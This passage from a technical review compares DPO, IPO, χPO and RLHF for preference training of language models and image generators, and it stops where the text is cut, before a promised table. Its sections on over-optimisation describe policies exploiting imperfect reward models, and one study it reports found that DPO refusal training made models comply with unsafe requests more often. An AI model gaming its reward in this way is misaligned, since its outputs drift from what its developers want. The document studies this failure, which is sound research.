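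More training data may also reverse the result. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on a much larger part of UltraFeedback, and the explicit reward scored higher on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover maths and code. The amount of data could explain why Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data, whereas Razin and colleagues found one of about 11 points. With only 2,000 training pairs, even new answers from the same dataset will contain many unfamiliar phrasings.

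Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the explicit reward's advantage, using Llama 3.1 8B. An explicit reward uses only the representation at the end of the answer, while an implicit reward depends on the representations along the way. Averaging the explicit reward over the whole answer did not remove its advantage, and neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) favours separate reward models partly because DPO-based ones can entangle the reward with the reference model, but this experiment suggests that the reference model is not the main problem.

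The added scoring layer isn't essential either. Razin and colleagues tried a third kind of scorer, which asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. On chat, it handled rewording about as well as the explicit reward. After training on maths, it was 91.8% accurate on the RewardBench maths questions. The implicit reward seems to do worse because its score comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

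### Explicit reward models also lose accuracy

Lin and colleagues' explicit rewards lost about 10 points of accuracy on average when tested on datasets they hadn't trained on, more than three times the gap between the two kinds of reward. Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so it is fairer to compare rewards on the same test. On Anthropic's dialogue data, an explicit reward built from Gemma 2B was 70.4% accurate when trained on that dataset, 58.0% when trained on UltraFeedback and 54.2% when trained on Chatbot Arena. But on Chatbot Arena's own pairs, the reward trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena.

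Changes that preserve an answer's meaning can also cause errors. The benchmark *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations, including paraphrasing, to the inputs in RewardBench. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the benchmark, reports that even minor edits cause large drops in accuracy, and attributes the drops to reward models' reliance on superficial features such as formatting. Explicit rewards are therefore still sensitive to wording, though less so than implicit ones.

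A reward model may also fail to account for what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested this by having language models write four answers to a question in different styles, then write a new prompt to suit each answer. One prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another for an engaging explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A scorer has to pick the answer that fits the prompt, although all four reasonably answer the original question.

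Zhou and Li tested 24 scorers. The best ranked 70% of pairs correctly. None picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Size did not help much. A reward model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as a 235-billion-parameter general-purpose language model that ranked all four answers together. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the scores might differ on real requests.

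*RMGAP* is also the nearest thing to a 2026 replication of the comparison between explicit and implicit rewards. It includes a reward model and a DPO policy from the Tülu 3 project, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit reward ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward. When choosing among four answers, the explicit reward was right 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward 31.1%. The explicit reward did better, as expected, but the two models trained on different data, so the kind of reward may not be the only cause of the gap. Both models are also no larger than the largest ones in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

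Other recent work tries to improve explicit scorers by having them reason first. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a reward model that takes as input both an answer and reasoning written by a language model. The researchers found that ordinary reward models overfitted their training data and did worse on new datasets. With the reasoning, accuracy averaged 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, two benchmarks unlike the training data. These results were also better than when the reasoning model judged the answers by itself.

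*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a similar benefit for value networks, which predict a policy's eventual score during reinforcement learning. On familiar problems, a network that generates text before predicting was only modestly more accurate than a standard one. Its advantage grew as the problems became less familiar, and on AIME 2024, a maths competition, its error was less than half the standard network's. These networks do not learn from preference pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. Razin and colleagues' "Yes" scorer, which did no reasoning, was no better than an ordinary explicit reward on reworded chat, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning itself.

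### From better ranking to better writing

These accuracy figures do not directly show which method produces the better policy. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, a policy whose implicit reward was almost perfect could not write a correct answer. Tang and colleagues also found that policies that ranked pairs better could write worse outputs.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a more accurate scorer gives better results when it labels new pairs. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of online DPO on a different set of prompts. In each round, the policy generated eight answers to every prompt, and a scorer picked the best and worst. The scorer was either an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback or the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. The table shows how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length.

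| Stage | Explicit reward as labeller | Implicit reward as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After offline DPO | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After one round | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| After two rounds | 13.9% | 11.1% |

The explicit and implicit rewards were learned from the same preference data, but the explicit reward produced more than three times as much improvement after offline DPO. This is good evidence for using a separate reward model in online DPO, though it comes from one small model and one benchmark. It is less relevant to a developer who stops after offline DPO, because the policy then never uses the implicit reward to label anything.

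Choosing between explicit reward models by their accuracy is much less reliable. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, using 13 reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth for quality. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and in some cases negative. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* had similarly found that a big gain on RewardBench did not improve the policy.

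Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although large errors in the reward distort the ideal policy far more than small ones. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, rather than by its average prediction error.

Shang and colleagues point out that some mistakes in the reward do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average, so it usually doesn't matter how far below the average a bad output scores. Mistakes about outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect.

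Other reward model mistakes can help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. In Shang and colleagues' simplest model, the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage over the average, which here is 0.162 for the mediocre answer and 0.0018 for the best. The policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the push towards it becomes slightly negative, and the policy moves straight towards the best answer.

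A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3 1.7B, which had to follow two formatting rules in every answer. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. In that case, giving credit only when an answer followed both rules could teach it both. When the rules were about equally easy at the start, both ways of scoring tended to work well.

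In Razin and colleagues' experiments, explicit rewards also separated the two outputs of a pair more widely than implicit rewards did, relative to the overall spread of each reward's scores. Earlier theoretical work found that small differences in reward can make reinforcement learning very slow, so the wider gaps may be another advantage of explicit rewards that accuracy does not measure.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the test by ignoring ranking mistakes when the losing output scores below the policy's average. The revised measure depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can score well with one policy and badly with another. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

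## What happens when training pushes too hard on a learned preference

A reward learned from preferences is only accurate up to a point, and if training keeps raising the score past that point, the outputs get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers first measured the effect carefully in RLHF, where the policy is trained to score well on an imperfect reward model. The same problem occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model.

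### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to compare the score a policy was trained on with the true quality of its outputs. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO.

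As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The policy has therefore lost everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the value at the peak.

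Larger proxies had the same $a$ but a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty helped less than its role in RLHF suggests. They left it out of most runs, and when they added it, the gold score at any given divergence did not improve. The effect was much like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their design also treats the gold model's labels as the truth, so it leaves out the error that arises because real labels can differ from what people want.

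### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in direct methods. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained each combination of model and loss at seven values of $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ lets a policy move further from the reference model, so the policies had different "KL budgets". They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the policies' summaries of 256 unseen posts with those in the dataset.

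With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose with the KL budget at first and then fell. With the larger budgets, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved furthest from it and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, and showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

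Gao and colleagues' formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula. The experiment included no RLHF policies, so it can't show whether DPO over-optimises sooner than RLHF.

A version of DPO with a length penalty also deteriorated, so longer summaries could not fully explain the problem. The usual training statistics were not useful for deciding when to stop, because among policies of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy was clearly related to the win rate.

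### An output that appears in no pair

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three outputs and a dataset of one comparison, in which A beats B.

| Output | Reference model | A policy with zero DPO loss | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
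| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the policy produces A with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so the policy can put 90% of its probability on C, an output that nobody has judged and the reference model never produces. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

The example depends heavily on C's reference probability being exactly zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines DPO so that a policy may not use outputs with zero reference probability, which rules the example out. Real language models give every output at least a tiny probability. Suppose the reference model writes C once in 10,000 attempts and $\beta$ is 0.1. RLHF could then also produce a policy very close to the one in the middle column, if its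 reward model scored C about 1.1 points above A and B far below both. Such a reward model would fit the single comparison almost perfectly.

RLHF and offline DPO still differ in practice because RLHF samples from the policy. Once C appears in those samples, the KL penalty can push its probability back down, whereas offline DPO never samples C. Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. Both the reward model and DPO overrated some responses that were missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

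A preference dataset covers a tiny share of all possible texts, so a great many policies fit it equally well. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on one preference between two paths through a tree, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a lot of probability to paths that were in neither the preference pair nor the earlier fine-tuning data. Repeating the DPO run gave noticeably different results.

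### Likelihood displacement

The preferred outputs can become less likely during training even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Whether it matters depends on which outputs gain the lost probability.

Preferred outputs can be expected to lose some probability during DPO, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on them first. The model then already imitates them closely, so almost any change to the policy will make them less likely on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred outputs lost probability, and declined only later.

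In other cases the probability moves to outputs that mean the opposite of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the probability of variants such as "yes" rose, which is harmless. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

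Their explanation is that a language model summarises the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own. In a simplified example, the vectors have one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the summary in the direction of −2 − (−3) = +1, towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the score of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 1, as intended, but both scores fall while the score of "Yes" rises. Real models have thousands of dimensions and also adjust the token vectors during training, but the same thing can happen when the two answers are similar.

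For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two answers in a pair were. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with similarity scores that differed between groups. The more similar the two answers in each pair were by this measure, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

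In the most worrying experiment, safety training made models refuse unsafe requests less often. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each wrote two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked which answers were refusals, and the researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer refusing. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. After training, Gemma's refusal rate had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on new prompts.

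Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores solved the problem and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. These results may help explain why DPO led to safer answers in Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment after they removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. Refusal training is riskier because the preferred answer is a refusal, and the opposite of a refusal is a harmful answer.

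### One-sided labels and IPO's finite target

DPO keeps widening the gap between a pair's implicit rewards when every label for that pair favours the same output, as is necessarily the case for the many pairs with only one label. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 but, with $\beta=0.1$, multiplies the preferred output's probability relative to the other's by $e^{50}$. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred outputs ended up with almost no probability.

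Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that a regularised reward model offers some protection here. Suppose every label favours A over B, but regularisation limits the difference between their rewards to 2. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the best RLHF policy chooses A over B 88% of the time. Fitting DPO to the same labels pushes that figure towards 100%.

This is a good argument against training DPO to convergence, but developers can stop DPO early. An imperfectly fitted reward model is not a reliable safeguard either. Gao and colleagues' labels were also one-sided, because they always favoured the output that the gold model scored higher. Their policies still over-optimised the proxy reward models, though mostly in runs without a KL penalty.

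IPO instead gives the gap a finite target. Using $\ell$ for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, its loss is

$$\Big(\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The target follows from IPO's use of win rates as rewards. Suppose the comparison distribution draws A and B equally often and people always prefer A. A ties with itself and beats B, so its win rate is 75%, while B's is 25%. The target is the difference divided by $\beta$, which is $0.5/\beta$. If only 70% of people prefer A, the labels favouring A pull the gap towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rest pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$, so it settles at $0.2/\beta$.

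With one label per pair, IPO gives every pair the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs where the true difference is small and weakens it where the difference is large. The target can also be too low to correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still favour the worse output. If the reference model favours the worse output by 10 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, IPO's target policy still favours it by about 3.7 to 1.

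IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap between the two outputs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO in their one-token experiments as well. IPO's finite target for that gap may still explain why it over-optimised less than DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' tests.

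### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar outputs

Huang and colleagues think that the KL penalty is the wrong tool for the job because it grows too slowly when the policy favours outputs that the data barely covers. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), keeps the KL penalty and adds one based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Let $z$ be an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Where DPO uses $\log z$ in its loss, χPO uses

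$$z+\log z.$$

Raising $z$ from 100 to 200 adds only 0.69 to its logarithm but about 100.7 to this sum. Under χPO, a much smaller change in probability therefore corresponds to the same difference in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a rare output up to 22,000 times as likely, compared with about 9 times under χPO's penalty.

An example from the paper with four possible outputs shows why this helps. The reference model writes a safe choice 50% of the time, each of two rare outputs 5% of the time, and a bad output the remaining 40%. The safe choice has a reward of 0.5, one rare output has a reward of 1, and the other two outputs have a reward of 0. If the dataset contains neither rare output, training can only guess which one is good. The table gives the average true reward after a wrong guess and after a correct one.

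| Policy | Wrong guess | Correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With $\beta=0.1$, DPO puts nearly all the probability on its guess. A higher $\beta$ limits the loss when the guess is wrong, but also removes most of the possible gain when it is right. χPO does slightly better than DPO with $\beta=0.3$ in both cases. The advantage is small here, but Huang and colleagues prove that it grows as the dataset gets larger and the two outputs get correspondingly rarer.

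χPO also has a proven general guarantee. For any policy $\pi$, let $C$ be the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over that policy's own outputs. In the example, $C$ is 2 for a policy that always makes the safe choice and 20 for one that always writes the good rare output. When trained on $n$ pairs with a suitable $\beta$, χPO falls short of $\pi$ by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, leaving out factors for the range of rewards and the size of the network. It can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, meaning one with a small $C$. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might choose.

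The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal policy, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the reference model generated the outputs in the pairs. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the win rates below, which are averages of three runs.

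| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting of one pass and $\beta=0.05$, the two methods perform about the same. Poor settings harm χPO much less than the other method, though χPO also got worse after four passes with the higher $\beta$.

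The best recent evidence at a larger scale supports a different remedy. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that χPO's guarantee assumes the reference model wrote the pairs, when developers often use pairs written by other models. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot obtain.

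PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the policy on each, using a modified DPO loss. It then scores each output by the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it, after a correction that puts the probabilities on a common scale. Suppose three policies give one answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, and all give another answer 0.15. The first answer has the higher average, but PEPO makes the second 15 times as likely because its lowest probability is 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the first.

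Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and still performed well with the 34-billion-parameter Yi model. This suggests that caution about poorly covered outputs remains useful in models much larger than Huang and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about χPO itself, and many current models are far larger than 34 billion parameters. PEPO's guarantee also covers only a simplified setting with a limited number of prompts and responses. The method has to run several policies to generate each answer, and its exact sampling procedure takes longer when those policies disagree.

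### Which failure is easier to catch

With RLHF, developers can't detect falling quality from the reward model's score alone, because the score keeps rising. They can instead have people or a stronger model judge some of the outputs and check whether those judgments diverge from the score. They can then examine the outputs that the reward model overrates and train a better reward model. The same applies to image generators, which also learn to exploit their scorers.

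Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much replacing the reward model could help. If developers split a run into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each, the formula predicts that the gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage add up to $d$. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

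After offline DPO, the implicit reward cannot be replaced without retraining the policy, because both come from the same network. Developers can track the probability of the preferred outputs with little extra computation, but a fall does not necessarily mean that training is failing, since it also happens in successful runs. Barla and colleagues add that the loss on held-out pairs does not reliably show when to stop. Developers therefore have to sample outputs during training and have them judged, so they still need a scorer for evaluation even though the policy never trains on its scores.

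DPO's fixed dataset makes risky pairs easier to find before training begins, because developers already know every pair the policy will train on. Razin and colleagues' similarity score can flag the risky ones with only one pass of the starting model over the dataset.

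## Evidence from image generators

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models. Image generators are a useful second test because few qualities of a picture can be checked against a correct answer. Reinforcement learning therefore usually depends on a learned scorer, whose mistakes are often easy to see in the pictures.

### Why DPO does not transfer directly

Many image generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to real pictures and having a network estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of it at each of 20 to 50 steps, guided by the prompt. It usually works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which another network turns into pixels at the end.

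DPO requires the probability of a finished output. For a language model, this is the product of the token probabilities. A diffusion model has no equivalent calculation for a finished picture, because many different sequences of steps could produce the same one. It can give the probability of one recorded sequence, but training on that number means keeping the calculations for every step in memory. Yang and colleagues, who developed D3PO, put the memory use at about 6 GB per latent, even when they trained only a small add-on to the network. A full sequence would need more than 100 GB.

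D3PO and Diffusion-DPO, both from 2023, avoid this problem in different ways.

### D3PO trains on one step at a time

D3PO treats the making of a picture as a series of decisions. At each step, the "state" is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the "action" is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. The model draws each action from a normal distribution, so the probability of an action is easy to compute. Training works as follows:

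1. The model makes two or more pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and the program saves every step.
2. A person picks the better finished picture.
3. The program assumes that each step towards the winner was better than the matching step towards the loser.
4. It applies the DPO loss to one pair of matching steps at a time.

For step $i$, with states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, the loss is

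$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)}\right).$$

Only one step has to be in memory, and a single human choice between two 20-step pictures yields 20 training examples.

The theory behind D3PO is less rigorous than the theory behind DPO for text. DPO works because the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for two outputs with the same prompt, so it cancels. In D3PO, the two images share only their first state. Each later state has its own normalising term, and these terms need not cancel, but Yang and colleagues' formula omits them.

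The third assumption is also crude, since a picture can lose because of a deformed hand even though its early steps gave it the better composition. Yang and colleagues prove that their approximation is accurate if the eventual reward varies little after a given step. This condition seems least likely to hold for the earliest steps, which leave most of the picture undecided, so the evidence for D3PO comes mainly from experiments.

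### Diffusion-DPO uses the denoising error

Diffusion-DPO, from Wallace and colleagues, needs no saved steps at all. It relies on the link between how probable a model finds a picture and how well it can remove noise from that picture. The program takes a finished picture, adds known noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $t$ to get $x_t$, and measures the squared error of the network's estimate:

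$$e_\theta=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

The implicit reward then becomes the amount by which the policy's error is lower than the reference model's, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(B\big[(e_{\text{ref}}^w-e_\theta^w)-(e_{\text{ref}}^l-e_\theta^l)\big]\Big),$$

where $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss over single steps is never lower than the loss computed from the average over the whole sequence. The first is therefore an upper bound on the second, and reducing it lowers that bound. The method also approximates the steps that produced a picture by adding noise to the finished picture instead of retracing them. This lets developers use pairs of pictures from any source, including other generators.

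As with text, the loss depends only on a gap, here between how much the policy's error differs from the reference model's on the winner and on the loser. Suppose $B$ is 100 and the reference model's error is 0.200 on both pictures. If training lowers the policy's error on the winner to 0.190 and leaves its error on the loser unchanged, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. If training instead raises the errors to 0.210 on the winner and 0.230 on the loser, the loss falls further, to 0.127, although the policy has become worse at denoising both.

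### What direct training achieved

Yang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment with D3PO, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the first, a program computed the preferences, favouring small file sizes, large file sizes or high scores from an existing predictor of aesthetic quality, depending on the experiment. D3PO was trained only on which picture in each pair scored higher, whereas three other methods used the scores themselves. Over 400 rounds of 80 pictures each, D3PO did about as well as the other methods.

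This shows that comparisons are enough to optimise a known score, and that the crude assumption about steps does not ruin training. It gives little evidence about errors in learned reward models, because the same function supplied the preferences and measured success.

In the second kind, people judged the pictures. The researchers chose tasks for which they knew of no reliable scorer:

- **Hands.** People sorted 1,000 pictures of a hand in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose.
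- **Anime characters.** With another generator, Anything v5, the share of deformed bodies fell quickly at first and then levelled off.
- **Safety.** The prompts were suggestive phrases such as "provocative art". One person labelled 1,000 pictures in each of ten rounds and another checked the labels. By the end the model consistently produced safe pictures.

None of these three tests included a rival method, so they show that direct training can work without a scorer but not that it works better than RLHF.

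A fourth task, matching the picture to the prompt, did compare D3PO with other methods. Sixteen people compared pictures for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Five other raters then judged the results on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's picture 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original model, 11% for a model that imitated the preferred pictures, and 18.7% for a method that used a reward model to weight the imitation loss. This last method is a weaker baseline than full RLHF, which would have trained the policy on new pictures scored by the reward model.

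The human-labelled experiments were also online, because people judged new pictures from the latest model in every round. The fresh samples may have contributed as much to their success as the absence of a reward model.

In the main test of Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, offline on Pick-a-Pic, an existing dataset of human choices between pictures. Human raters preferred its images to those of the original SDXL about 70% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on another. The results show that a fixed set of human choices can improve a strong generator, but the test did not include a model trained with RLHF on the same choices.

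### DPO and GRPO with the same scorers

Autoregressive image generators produce a picture one token at a time, much as a language model writes text, so DPO and GRPO work on them almost unchanged. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on one such generator, Janus-Pro.

DPO and GRPO trained on the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed descriptions with several objects. Both used four pictures per prompt, the same reward model and about the same total computation. For DPO, the starting model made the pictures in advance, and the pictures that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a pair. GRPO made new pictures throughout training. The trained policies were then tested on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts all begin with "a photo of".

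| Reward model | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 53.9 | 50.5 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ImageReward | 55.7 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.9 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 55.1 | 53.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Benchmark's own scoring tools | 57.8 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

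HPS and ImageReward learned from human choices between pictures. UnifiedReward and the fine-tuned ORM are language models that can also examine images.

With every reward model, DPO scored higher than GRPO inside the training domain, by 2.0 to 7.8 points, and lower outside it, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. With HPS and ImageReward, DPO fell slightly below the starting model on GenEval. DPO was particularly weak at counting. With HPS, it lowered the counting score from 54.4 to 48.1, while GRPO raised it to 60.6. DPO was better at giving each object the right colour, scoring 70.3 against GRPO's 63.0.

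On familiar prompts, the choice of method mattered more than the reward model, since DPO's lowest score was higher than GRPO's highest. The reward model mattered more on GenEval, where DPO with UnifiedReward beat GRPO with any other scorer. Changing the reward model moved DPO's GenEval score by up to 2.7 points and GRPO's by up to 1.8.

How well the reward models generalise seems to explain the ranking. Tong and colleagues used three of them to pick the best of four pictures for each GenEval prompt. The pictures picked by UnifiedReward scored 84.5, those picked by ImageReward 82.4 and those picked by HPS 82.1, the same order as after training. All three scores are higher than any trained policy's.

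DPO's lead on familiar prompts is surprising, because online methods had usually beaten offline DPO on text. DPO may have moved the policy further from its starting point, which would raise scores on familiar prompts and lower them elsewhere. Every run used a reward model, so the study compares two ways of using one and does not test training without one.

### What Flow-GRPO teaches a generator

Flow-GRPO applied GRPO to flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. The starting noise normally determines a flow model's picture entirely, so the steps have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust. Flow-GRPO adds a little noise at each step and corrects the model's direction so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution whose centre the network controls.

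The policy generates a group of images for each prompt (24 in the released version), and a scorer grades them. GRPO then updates the policy, treating denoising steps as it would treat tokens in text, with the usual KL penalty. To save time, the policy uses 10 denoising steps in training instead of the 40 it uses in evaluation.

Like D3PO, Flow-GRPO gives every step equal credit for the finished picture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers that followed, many of which try to divide the credit more precisely. One method, DenseGRPO, predicts the finished picture from each intermediate step and credits the step with the change in score. A separate scorer is an advantage here because people could hardly label all those predictions.

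Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. The reward came from an object detector and a set of rules, so it was closer to a checkable reward than to a model of human preferences. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (November 2026) asked how much of that gain the starting model could already have produced with more attempts.

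The evaluation used 32 images for each of 553 prompts, with the same starting noise before and after training, and required the exact number of objects. The last column shows how many attempts the starting model needs to match one attempt by the trained model.

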